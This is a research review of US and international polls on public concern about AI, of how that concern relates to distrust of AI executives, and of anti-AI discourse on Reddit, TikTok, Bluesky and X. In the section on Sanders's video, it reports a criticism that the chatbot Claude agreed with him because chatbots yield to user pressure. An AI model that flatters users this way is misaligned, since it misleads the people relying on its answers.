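Quinnipiac also found that 80 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, compared with 52 per cent in Pew's poll. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, while Quinnipiac asked about each separately and found that 35 per cent were excited. Someone who feels a good deal of both counts as concerned in Quinnipiac's poll but not in Pew's.

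In the Quinnipiac poll, members of Generation Z were no more concerned about AI than older adults, but they were the most pessimistic about work, with 81 per cent expecting fewer job opportunities. A Gallup survey, quoted in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, found that only 18 per cent of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI.

### Which worries come first

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the widest list of worries. The center surveyed about 1,300 adults on how AI would affect different areas of life over the next ten years. It asked about seven areas in February and March and six more in June and July, so the ranking is approximate. Respondents were most pessimistic about personal privacy, with 69 per cent expecting a negative effect, followed by children's safety online (61), jobs (58) and the accuracy of news (51). Medical research was the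 only area in which more people expected good than harm, by 57 per cent to 16.

Jobs come up in almost every poll, but people worry more about other people's jobs than their own. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 30 per cent of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

People may worry more about fake news and images than some of these rankings suggest. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults about eight possible outcomes of AI. Respondents worried most about realistic fake photos and audio in an election, with almost 40 per cent "extremely concerned".

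Power bills rank lower when people think about AI in general, but matter much more when they are asked about a data centre nearby. Thirty-eight per cent of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs, and 26 per cent were unsure. Quinnipiac found that 65 per cent of adults opposed a data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72 per cent, or about 47 per cent of all adults, gave electricity costs as a reason.

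Large majorities are also uneasy about the speed and control of AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) takes its headline figure from an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October, in which 27 per cent thought the pace about right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. These answers show what people want from the government, which is not quite the same as what they fear, because people can think a safeguard is very important without expecting the harm it is meant to prevent.

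None of these polls ranks extinction against other worries, so the best evidence on that ranking is still the Seismic Foundation's finding that extinction came last. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, a study of 330 Americans discussed below, found that the public fears AI getting out of control, but people can fear that without thinking AI will kill everyone.

Many people expect AI to make the rich richer, but it is unclear how much this worries them compared with other issues. In an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026, 64 per cent thought it unlikely that AI's economic gains would benefit everyone, according to AllMind AI's *Most Americans say AI development is moving too fast*. In Morning Consult's list of complaints about AI companies, putting profit before the public good ranked below misinformation and jobs.

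### Three ways to connect distrust and worry

Distrust of AI leaders could make people worry about AI. Hardly anyone can inspect an AI model, so people may judge how dangerous it is by the character of those in charge. If so, distrust should come before worry, people who have no opinion of the leaders should worry less, and a scandal involving a chief executive should make the technology seem more frightening.

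Worry about AI could instead produce distrust of its leaders. A person who expects to lose work to AI may come to resent the people selling it. In that case, worry should appear before distrust, and leaders should become more popular if AI turns out well.

Distrust of AI leaders and concern about AI could both follow from an older distrust of institutions. People who distrust AI leaders should then also distrust banks, governments and the press. Among people who distrust institutions equally, most of the link between distrusting AI leaders and worrying about AI should disappear.

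A single survey cannot show which of these accounts is correct. Suppose Maria stopped trusting technology executives after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and expected the worst when they moved into AI. Tom, an illustrator, lost work to image generators and then came to loathe the companies behind them. Ruth has distrusted every large institution since the 2008 financial crisis. All three would tell a pollster the same thing, that they worry about AI and don't trust its makers.

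### Surveys that measured trust and risk together

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each of several characteristics mattered with the others held constant. People who thought AI was a high risk were more likely to want regulation. Neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government made a significant difference.

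Distrust may still be important despite this result. If it increases support for regulation only by making people worry, a model that already includes worry would show no separate effect of distrust. The result does suggest that people who distrust the companies but see little risk in AI don't especially want regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg also had people choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred government authority to self-regulation by technology firms more strongly than other respondents did. One would expect the opposite if resentment of a technology elite were behind the demand for public control.

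Palm and colleagues come closer to the question because they measured concern itself, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also asked whether Silicon Valley's innovators should have the freedom to innovate, on another seven-point scale. Each extra point of agreement went with 0.17 points less concern, after allowing for party, gender, income and several other things. There are six steps between the strongest disagreement and the strongest agreement, so the difference between the two extremes is

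6 × 0.17 = 1.02 points.

That is a fairly large difference, given that average concern was 4.45. But the question is about policy, so it is a poor measure of trust. Someone who thinks AI is harmless will probably want to leave its developers alone, whatever they think of them as people.

Palm and colleagues found an equally strong link between concern about AI and faith in science. People who thought science can overcome almost any problem were less worried than people who thought it creates new ones. This suggests that views of AI partly reflect a broader outlook on technology. Palm and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Yang and colleagues that asked directly about trust in scientists and technology companies to act responsibly. People who trusted the scientists more tended to be more supportive of AI development and to see its benefits more favorably relative to its risks.

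Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* describes a twelve-country survey that found trust in AI was closely related to trust in the companies that make it. People who reported good experiences with AI were also more trusting. Good experiences may improve a company's reputation, or people who already trust the company may judge its products more favorably.

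### Which came first

The timing is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that dislike of AI leaders makes people afraid of AI. Concern rose by 14 points between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, when few Americans are likely to have had a firm opinion of Altman, and half of adults still did not know who Amodei was in April 2026. However, people may already have distrusted technology companies in general when concern rose.

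Trust and worry have also not always changed together. *Americans and AI 2026*, another Pew report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 59 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was the same in 2024, although the share expecting AI to cost jobs had since risen by seven points. In Gallup's survey, 27 per cent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026, slightly more than in 2023, but almost as many people as before thought AI did more harm than good.

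Young adults became both more concerned about AI and less trusting of the businesses that use it. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Gallup's respondents aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36 to 47 per cent, and the share who trusted businesses to use it responsibly fell from 30 to 20 per cent. Both changes happened between the same two surveys, so the figures can't show which came first.

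Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help show how distrust of AI leaders relates to concern about AI. Annenberg did this with 1,241 adults in 2026 and found that opposition to data centres in their area rose by about 12 points in four months, while their view of AI's overall impact on the country hardly changed. So people can turn against the companies' data centres without becoming more worried about AI. But Annenberg did not ask about trust in AI leaders.

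Researchers can use a survey of this kind to check whether distrust in one round predicts a later increase in worry, or the reverse. Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues used such a method in *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, with three rounds of interviews with American employees, but they studied trust in AI itself rather than trust in the people who make it.

### What experiments add

Experiments can test more directly whether distrust causes concern about AI, because researchers control what each participant reads. In *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025), suspicion about whose interests an AI served increased worry. The study had 400 Americans read about an invented banking chatbot, which was described, at random, as serving either the customers' interests or the bank's. Those who read that it served the bank saw technology of this kind as a greater threat to society,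 by 3.35 to 2.80 on a seven-point scale. They also agreed more with conspiracy theories about it, such as the claim that governments or corporations use it to control society.

The influence also seems to run the other way, since making AI sound more powerful can make people more suspicious of whoever might be behind it. In an experiment with an invented shopping app, people who read that the AI could act without instructions scored 3.74 for conspiracy belief, against 2.83 for people who read that it needed instructions. Both groups were about equally likely to read that the app served its developers. A greater sense of threat explained part of the effect for the shopping app, but not for a banking chatbot.

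Both effects could therefore be real, but the experiments don't show how much either matters in ordinary life. People were responding just after reading a short description of a fictional product, and believing in a plot to control society goes well beyond distrusting Sam Altman.

### Amodei's "crisis of trust"

In his August 2026 post tracing public distrust back decades, Amodei called the negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust", according to Common Dreams. He doubted that any public relations campaign could change that view, and said one of the few things that might was "actually curing cancer".

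An essay in IPS Journal makes a similar case by comparing AI with vaccines. The share of Americans who consider vaccination extremely important fell from 64 per cent in 2001 to 40 per cent in 2024. The essay attributes this more to declining trust in drug companies, regulators and other institutions than to any new evidence about vaccines.

*Attitudes towards AI*, a study of personality, gives some support for this. It reports that Americans with a stronger general tendency to believe in conspiracies had a more negative view of AI, after allowing for age, gender and other personality traits. One of the questions was whether many important things happen that the public never hears about. A suspicion that broad is unlikely to come from AI alone. The sample was only 298 online workers, two-thirds of them men, who were slightly positive about AI on average, so they were not much like the rest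 of the country.

Other evidence suggests that people distrust the technology industry in particular, whereas Amodei wrote that ordinary people do not trust companies in general. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) found that 67 per cent of Americans trusted banks at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, compared with 66 per cent for schools, 58 per cent for the military and 47 per cent for technology companies.

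Distrust that goes back decades can't by itself explain why concern about AI jumped in 2023, or why it rose so fast among young adults after 2024. It may have made people quick to think badly of AI, but something about AI, or about what people heard of it, must also have changed.

His remedy is doubtful too. Most of Annenberg's respondents already expected AI to help medical research, yet about twice as many expected its overall impact on the country to be negative as expected it to be positive. An actual cure might still improve AI's reputation more than the hope of one.

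### The new gap between the parties

Some of the distrust is recent and depends on party. In Pew's 2024 survey, 60 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in AI companies. By February 2026, that share had fallen to 53 per cent among Republicans and risen to 65 per cent among Democrats. The overall share stayed at 59 per cent because the two changes cancelled out.

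The Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of America's most visible companies, shows the same split. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of 1 point. It ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Anthropic's fight with the Trump administration may have protected it from Democrats' growing dislike of the industry.

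Worry has split along party lines as well. In May 2024, Palm and colleagues found no link between party and concern after adjusting for other differences. By March 2026, 49 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI. In the October AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The size of the gap varies, though. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, the figures were 71 per cent for Democrats and 66 per cent for Republicans.

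The change of president is the obvious common cause. Trump supports the industry, and technology executives have courted him. Pew found that Republicans also became more confident that the government could regulate AI effectively, while the share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose by 20 points. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in Public Opinion Quarterly that found beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divides and warned that politicians could exploit this.

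If party loyalty can change both trust and worry within two years, then the distrust of institutions that people bring to AI depends partly on who is in power. The most likely explanation is that fears about jobs and privacy would exist under almost any executives, that suspicion of technology companies makes those fears worse, and that party loyalty now affects both the fears and the suspicion.

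### Are the worried people populists?

No survey found so far is adequate to show how distrust of AI leaders relates to public concern about AI. Researchers would have to measure populist beliefs, worry about AI and trust in its leaders in the same representative sample, with questions about other institutions for comparison, and each existing study lacks at least one of these elements.

The most relevant work on populism is Manschein's 2023 master's thesis, *AI and the Future of Politics*. He ran an online experiment with 752 people to test whether exposure to AI makes people more populist by making them anxious about their future status. The experiment did not test whether populists worry more about AI or blame AI leaders for it.

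The other studies measure belief in conspiracies. *Dark Future* presents a 30-question scale of conspiracy beliefs about AI, tested on 788 Turkish participants with an average age of 25. Such a scale can't replace a measure of populism, because populism doesn't require belief in a secret plan. Zhao and colleagues' questions have the further problem of combining theories in which powerful people misuse AI with theories in which the AI itself is the plotter. Only the first kind blames an elite.

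The claim that populist feeling drives public concern about AI is therefore untested. It may be true of some people, but worry is so common that many worried people must not be populists. Four-fifths of Americans are at least somewhat concerned about AI, including large majorities of both parties and every generation.

### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. In two Pew surveys cited in *Artificial Debates*, 47 per cent of experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11 per cent of the public. Seventy-six per cent of experts thought it would benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public.

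Lack of knowledge about AI does not seem to explain people's concern. In the Quinnipiac poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited (12 per cent against 3 per cent), so knowing more seems to go with stronger feelings in both directions. Experts often work in the field, so their optimism about their own prospects may be accurate but still be weak evidence about other people's.

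*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those of the 100 people on Time magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI. A third of those on the list were senior executives and 11 per cent were billionaires. The public worried about losing control to AI and saw few benefits, while the influential figures saw many and talked more about regulation. Among those on the list, academics, younger people and those who weren't billionaires had views closer to the public's.

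This comes closest to measuring a gap between the public and an AI elite, but the comparison is rough. The researchers took the influential figures' views from magazine interviews that focused on each person's achievements, and the public's from a website that asked about hopes and fears. They also suggest that the influential figures emphasise regulation to distract from making money, but the interviews can't establish that motive. The list of influential figures also includes academics and artists as well as executives.

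### Countries where concern is lower

Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. Stanford figures quoted by Axios show that the share of people worldwide who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025.

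Europeans fear for jobs about as much as Americans do but still expect more good from AI. Lahiri's *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* reports that 66 per cent of people in a European Commission survey thought AI would destroy more jobs than it creates. Yet 55 per cent expected it to have a positive effect on daily life over the next 20 years, and 35 per cent expected a negative one. When Pew asked Americans about AI's effect on society over the same period, 16 per cent said positive and 40 per cent negative. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because another 31 per cent of Americans said "equally positive and negative", while nine in ten Europeans chose either positive or negative.

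The IPS Journal essay attributes such differences to trust in government. At least half of people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden trust their government to do what is right, according to the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. People in all four countries are also much more excited about AI than Americans are. Sweden's inclusion suggests that enthusiasm is not limited to fast-growing economies. But four chosen examples are a weak test, and a proper one would compare trust and concern across every country in the survey.

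A public that is less worried about AI may want it regulated just as much. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, even though the Chinese preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant.

### Using AI without trusting its makers

Americans are using AI much more without coming to trust it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent used chatbots in 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024, although Pew changed the question slightly. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent in a year. The share who trusted its information most of the time stayed at about a fifth.

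People can distrust AI companies and still use chatbots, because they decide whether to use one based on whether it helps with the task at hand. In Pew's survey, 30 per cent of all adults, or roughly three-fifths of chatbot users, said chatbots made them more productive. Whether the company behind a chatbot will protect their data or put their neighbours out of work is a separate question, and one person's refusal to use ChatGPT would not change the answer. Some use is also hard to avoid. Sixty per cent of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 38 per cent of employed adults use chatbots for work, in some cases presumably because their employer expects it.

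Annenberg's summer survey shows which opinions differ between users and non-users.

| Per cent, by AI use in the past month | None | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| AI will have a negative effect on privacy | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64 | 60 | 60 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71 | 70 | 63 |

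Heavy users were far less pessimistic about AI overall. This may be because using it reassured them, or because pessimists avoid it. But they were just as worried about privacy as people who never used AI, and almost as opposed to data centres. AI companies may therefore be wrong to expect that people will trust them more as they use their products more.

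## What studies of online communities find, and how the claims spread

Social media posts could show whether people blame AI leaders without a pollster prompting them. Researchers have sorted hundreds of thousands of posts about AI, and they found that in communities that exist to argue about it, people mostly insult each other. None of the researchers counted how often people blame billionaires or executives for AI's dangers, and most of the evidence about how that idea spreads is anecdotal.

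### The CISPA study of Reddit

The largest study, *Anti-AI in the Wild*, comes from CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, the user-run communities that make up Reddit. The posts date from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 15 June 2026.

The researchers considered 74 subreddits. They took 39 general AI subreddits from earlier research and found 35 more through links between communities and searches for terms such as "AI art theft" and "ban AI". They read each one's name, description and 20 randomly chosen posts. They classed a subreddit as devoted to the AI dispute if its name or description showed that it supports, opposes or debates AI. If neither made this clear, at least 11 of the 20 posts had to support, oppose or debate AI. This left 15 anti-AI communities, four pro-AI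 communities and two mixed ones where the sides argue with each other. For comparison, the researchers added the four busiest general AI subreddits: ChatGPT, OpenAI, singularity and the misspelled ArtificialInteligence.

They then dropped deleted posts and posts with fewer than five words of text below the title, which left about 336,000. A toxic post, in their definition, is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave the discussion. Harsh criticism of AI or an AI company did not count unless it became insulting. Every toxic post also received one main target from six categories:

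- AI systems and the things they produce
- AI companies
- people who support or use AI
- people who oppose AI
- platforms, schools, employers and other institutions
- anything else, including several targets at once

Three researchers independently labelled a sample of 766 posts. Their agreement on toxicity in the communities devoted to the dispute was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their differences by discussion, then tested eight language models against the agreed labels. The best, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 0.72, and they used it to label the full collection. In the sample, it caught 88 of the 112 posts the researchers had labelled toxic and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 654.

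The model classified 30.0 per cent of posts in the communities devoted to the dispute as toxic, compared with 4.4 per cent in the general ones. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

| Type of community | Posts labelled | Toxic posts, % | Main target | Share of toxic posts, % | Share of all posts, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1 | People who support AI | 46.5 | 13.5 |
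| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6 | People who oppose AI | 67.2 | 23.9 |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7 | Both sides about equally | 80.2 | 19.8 |
| General | 270,869 | 4.4 | AI systems and companies | 67.5 | 3.0 |

In general communities, toxic attacks on AI systems or companies therefore made up

0.044 × 0.675 = 3.0 per cent of all posts,

while in anti-AI communities, toxic attacks on AI's supporters made up

0.291 × 0.465 = 13.5 per cent of all posts.

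About one in seven posts in anti-AI communities insults AI's supporters, while about one in 34 posts in general AI communities insults an AI system or company. But the general communities are so much bigger that they produced more of these insults in total, about 8,100 compared with about 5,600 in the anti-AI communities.

### Are elites the main target?

These figures are evidence against the idea that people online direct their hostility mainly at elites, at least in the communities where hostility is most common. The pro-AI communities were at least as rude as the anti-AI ones, which also suggests that users are fighting each other more than they are opposing the powerful. However, almost all the pro-AI posts came from one subreddit, DefendingAIArt, and the other three were much milder. The two sides also try to exclude each other. In 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI subreddit banned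 AI supporters by hand because the bots that usually did it were down, and in 2026 someone in a pro-AI subreddit asked why it didn't have such a bot.

Part of the reason may be that much of the quarrel is about art. Three subreddits (antiai, ArtistHate and Ai_art_is_not_art) supplied 77 per cent of the anti-AI posts, and two of them have names about art. An illustrator who hates AI images regularly meets people who post them, but is unlikely to meet an AI executive such as Sam Altman. Smaller anti-AI communities often had other targets. In clankers, whose name is an insult for robots, 84 per cent of toxic posts attacked AI systems. Of the 13 anti-AI communities with enough toxic posts to compare, only seven attacked AI's supporters more often than AI systems and companies. The 46.5 per cent figure therefore describes the biggest anti-AI communities better than the typical one.

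The general communities also offer little support for the idea. Their 67.5 per cent combines companies with AI systems, and the AI systems category includes anything an AI produces. It covers someone calling an AI-generated video "revolting garbage" or swearing at ChatGPT for getting a sum wrong.

Still, the study has no category for executives, so it can't show how much hostility AI leaders receive. An insult to Altman could count as an attack on an AI company or on a person who promotes AI. Some of the 46.5 per cent could therefore be abuse of AI leaders, although the examples Zhang and colleagues give are about enthusiasts in general.

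A bigger problem is that people can blame elites without being rude. A calm post saying that a few billionaires are gambling with everyone's lives uses the anti-elite framing, but it isn't toxic, so the study would record no target for it. A community could use this framing often and still show no toxicity in these figures.

The choice of material also affects the results. All the posts came from Reddit, and the researchers gave the model only the titles and text, without comments or images. Nearly half of the posts collected from the communities devoted to the dispute had no text below the title, and many of these were presumably pictures or memes. The sample was also weighted towards disputes about AI art rather than fears of catastrophe. AIDangers supplied under 4 per cent of the anti-AI posts, and the researchers left out ControlProblem, a subreddit about keeping AI under human control,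 because it was not general enough. They also left out technology and Futurology, where people with no special interest in AI might discuss its owners.

The model's errors are a smaller worry. The model and the humans both labeled 88 posts toxic. Their labels for the target differed on 30 of these, but most of the disagreements involved institutions or the "anything else" category. Only five were mix-ups between AI systems or companies and AI's supporters.

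The communities also discuss technical countermeasures against AI companies' use of their work, and members who discuss these countermeasures are less likely to post toxic content than others in the same subreddit.

### What people complain about elsewhere on Reddit

Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, came closer to counting complaints about elites. They gathered 798 Reddit posts about data centres, most of them recent, along with 102,328 comments. A language model classed 243 posts as opposed to data centres and 96 as favourable, and found no stance in the rest. The researchers then had software group the opposing posts by their reasons:

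- 104 posts (43 per cent) were about the use of water and electricity.
- 83 (34 per cent) were about contested approvals and secrecy.
- 31 (13 per cent) were about political opposition, such as calls for a pause in construction.
- 20 (8 per cent) were about political and corporate accountability, including who benefits and who pays.

Five posts fitted none of the groups. The last group is the smallest and the nearest to the anti-elite framing. If complaints about secret deals between developers and officials also count as anti-elite, the share rises to 42 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the definition. The typical post in the last group is fairly modest. In the one that Koyama and colleagues quote, the writer worries that residents will cover a data centre's operating costs for some years, and doesn't mention billionaires.

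Two choices make these percentages approximate. The software grouped the model's short explanations of its labels rather than the posts themselves. The rules also counted a post as opposed if it raised concerns about water, electricity, costs or health, though a person can worry about water and still want the data centre.

Reddit users discussing their work describe AI quite differently from those who go there to argue about it. *AI as a threat?* (2025) analysed posts from 2009 to 2024 in 72 forums for particular occupations, from actuaries to firefighters. Many members feared losing their jobs to AI, but they also increasingly used it and were generally willing to adapt. Those whose work relied on mathematics and problem-solving worried less. The study examined attitudes to AI at work and did not report whom people blamed for lost jobs.

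*Who is more polarized about AI*, a University of Rochester study, found a similar mixture in 33,912 comments from roughly the first six months after ChatGPT's release. Opinion was more divided in technology subreddits than elsewhere. People in other subreddits tended to say AI could improve society, though they also brought up job losses. Together with the CISPA results, this suggests that how angry Reddit looks depends heavily on which communities a researcher picks.

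### TikTok, YouTube, Bluesky and X

The best evidence from video platforms is *Memes > Doom*, an analysis of about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026 with more than two billion views in total. Language models classified the transcripts, using thresholds set with hand-checked samples. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that resisted it by about three to one. Most of the videos that embraced AI made no argument. Funny AI-generated clips and effects made up 43 per cent of them, and advice on careers and productivity another 25 per cent.

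Among the resisting videos, weighted by views, the largest topics were:

- theft of creative work, 22 per cent
- deepfakes and misinformation, 19 per cent
- job losses, 13 per cent
- general hatred of AI, 13 per cent
- existential risk, 8 per cent
- energy and data centres, 6 per cent

Blame for elites appeared mainly in the videos about job losses, which often accused a named person, such as Mark Zuckerberg, or a group, such as "Silicon Valley tech bros". The analysis gives no figure for how often. Some videos on other topics must also blame companies or their owners, so the 13 per cent is neither a minimum nor a maximum for anti-elite content.

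Two readers raised good objections in the comments. One pointed out that the analysis classified what creators made and ignored how viewers reacted, so a video with two million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" would count as enthusiasm. The other doubted that a meme made with AI shows a positive opinion of AI, since someone can use an image generator to mock the people who sell it.

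Most TikTok users probably see little anti-elite content of any kind. According to the University of Michigan's *Conspiracy content drives anti-establishment sentiment on TikTok, YouTube* (2025), less than 1 per cent of the content on a typical For You page, TikTok's personalised feed, expresses distrust of established institutions, though people who look for conspiracy content find such messages regularly. The study was not about AI and came out before the surge of hostility in 2026, but it is a good reason not to assume that one person's feed is typical.

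Users of Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, have a reputation for hating AI. Attie, an AI tool for building custom feeds, became the second-most-blocked account on the platform soon after Bluesky's developers released it in 2026. News reports attributed this to users' opposition to AI. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), a study based on interviews with 20 users of Bluesky and the similar network Mastodon, argues that the division into "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" is too simple. Blocking an AI tool is also weak evidence of hostility to AI leaders, since a user may only want to keep AI features out of a place they like.

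There is less to report about X. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) compared how news articles and Twitter posts describe AI, and found that the posts were more about social and political issues such as European law, while the articles were more about components such as smart home devices. Those categories are too broad to identify discussion of billionaires.

The Soufan Center, an American security research group, used manual reading and automated collection to study anti-AI posts for *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026). It found that much of the commentary was about AI concentrating wealth in the hands of "a few dozen stakeholders", which is the anti-elite framing. But the center gives no counts, and because it collected only anti-AI content, its sample can't show how common the view is among people who discuss AI.

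None of these studies covers right-wing forums. Conservatives make several of the same arguments against AI companies as the left, so it would be especially useful to study whether conservative online communities blame the same people, and what words they use.

### Clips of executives' own words

Nobody has measured the spread of the claim that an AI elite is endangering everyone. Doing so would require following the claim from one person or group to another. The existing evidence consists of view and upvote counts, which show how much attention a message received, and observers' accounts of why it caught on.

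Senator Bernie Sanders has made the most prominent use of executives' own statements. In *AI populism's warning shots*, Jasmine Sun describes one of his viral videos as largely clips of AI executives talking about their technology. According to The American Bazaar, a video Sanders shared includes Altman saying that people will buy intelligence "from us" as they buy water or electricity. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an op-ed on his Senate website, Sanders quotes Elon Musk saying that "AI and robots will replace all jobs" and Bill Gates saying that humans won't be needed "for most things". A speech in the Congressional Record includes the same two remarks and introduces them as the leaders of the AI revolution speaking "in their own words".

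The clips are clever because viewers don't have to trust Sanders. A Republican who would dismiss a socialist's warning about jobs may take it more seriously from Musk, and Musk can't easily deny saying it. Sun argues that executives developed this way of talking for investors and recruits, and that it sounds much worse to everyone else. The New Republic makes the same point about Altman and Amodei, whose predictions are better suited to raising money than to addressing the public in a shaky job market. Both explanations are plausible, but neither writer tested whether the clips changed anyone's mind.

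Quotations can also change as they spread. The American Bazaar quotes Alex Karp of Palantir as saying that AI "will destroy humanity's jobs". He almost certainly said "humanities jobs", because he went on to give the example of someone who, like him, studied philosophy at an elite school. The misheard word extends his claim from humanities graduates to everyone.

Sanders's conversation with the chatbot Claude was a weaker version of the same idea. The nine-minute video had about 2.6 million views by 1 April 2026, according to *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn't Hold Back* (2026). That was far more than the average of about 80,000 for videos in *Memes > Doom*, but some of the attention was scornful. One Reddit user complained that Sanders had used AI to confirm a decision he had already made. IBTimes UK reported a similar criticism, that Claude agreed with him because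 chatbots respond to pressure from the person they are talking to. The public can learn very little from a chatbot agreeing with a senator, and more from an executive who predicts mass unemployment, because his prediction reveals something about his own plans or beliefs.

Writers who want readers to reject the anti-elite argument also spread it. In December 2025 Sanders released a video calling for a halt to new data centres. In it he said of AI's billionaire backers, "I think these very rich men want even more wealth and more power". The next day the conservative site HotAir embedded the video and quoted that line in *Socialists Are the New Luddites* (2025).

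Koyama and colleagues provide the best measurement of how much attention Sanders attracts. Among Reddit posts opposing data centres, "Bernie Sanders" was the two-word phrase associated with the most engagement. The seven posts containing it drew 59,946 upvotes and comments, or about 8,600 per post. "CEO says" was also in the top five, because of posts about the head of IBM doubting that spending on AI data centres would pay off.

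In comments on the opposing posts, the phrases that gathered the most upvotes were mainly about power plants, nuclear power and cooling, so commenters were not necessarily talking about elites. In one sign of a shift, Koyama and colleagues found that "tech companies" and "big tech" were distinctive phrases only in the last period, from December 2025 to January 2026, when Sanders was campaigning for a pause. He may have encouraged people to talk about the companies, or noticed that they already were.

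Like the clips in Sanders's videos, Jacob Coxon's resignation posts were hard to dismiss as coming from someone who didn't understand AI, because he was an insider criticizing his own company.

### Memes and insults

Memes can spread the anti-elite framing without making an argument. In early 2026 a Belgian video agency, AiCandy, made a fake documentary set in a future where AI has taken most people's jobs. Elderly, overweight versions of Musk, Altman and Jeff Bezos run Energym, a chain of gyms where laid-off workers pedal exercise bikes to generate electricity for AI. The joke links two common worries about AI, job losses and electricity use, to three famous men. Jan De Loore, one of the video's makers, said he chose them because "they are the face" of AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Viral deepfake ad casts Musk, Bezos, and Altman as corpulent overlords*).

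De Loore does not oppose AI. His agency uses it to make its videos, and he says it has become easier to persuade clients to use AI in their advertisements. A classifier that treats AI-generated memes as a sign of enthusiasm could well label Energym pro-AI. The video went viral, but Quiroz-Gutierrez gives no view count, and nobody has measured whether people who laughed at it came to think worse of Musk.

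Judging by four terms, the slang of the AI dispute mocks AI systems, their output and their fans more than their owners. "Slop", Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025, is an insult for AI-generated content. "Clanker" is an insult for AI systems, and "cogsucker" for people who are attached to chatbots. "AI bro" comes closest to an anti-elite term, but it covers anyone who promotes AI, not just company leaders.

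Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that this vagueness has a political cost. They note that posters at anti-AI protests show everything from killer robots to surveillance cameras and figures on water use. In their view, treating "AI" as a single thing with a will of its own draws attention away from the companies and individuals behind it. The paper is a philosophical argument without measurements, but the insults are quite consistent with it. A protester who blames Altman by name, by contrast, identifies someone to hold responsible.

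Slang is also less common than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues first tried selecting posts by keywords such as "AI slop", "clanker" and "luddite", but the filter found fewer than 30 per cent of a sample of posts from the communities devoted to the dispute. People often expressed the conflict through images, memes and hints that only make sense to members, so a study that searches for a list of insults will miss most of these posts.

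### Surges after news events

Attention to AI rises sharply after news and then usually fades. In March 2025, when OpenAI released a new image generator and users posted large numbers of images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, posts in the communities devoted to the dispute rose by 141 per cent in a month. The share of toxic posts stayed between 28 and 32 per cent from February to April.

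This means that more people joined the argument, but it did not become ruder on average. The number of toxic posts still rises. If 30 of a community's 100 monthly posts are toxic, a 141 per cent increase in posts at the same rate of toxicity brings the toxic total to about 72. A regular reader who sees that increase could easily conclude that everyone had become angrier.

Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, found similar bursts on another platform. Posts about Musk's chatbot Grok jumped after a new release and again after a scandal over sexual images of children. Posts about Claude rose early in 2026, stayed high, and jumped further after events such as a backlash over its military use. Scandals can therefore bring people into the conversation, as new products do, though the researchers counted mentions and did not measure opinions.

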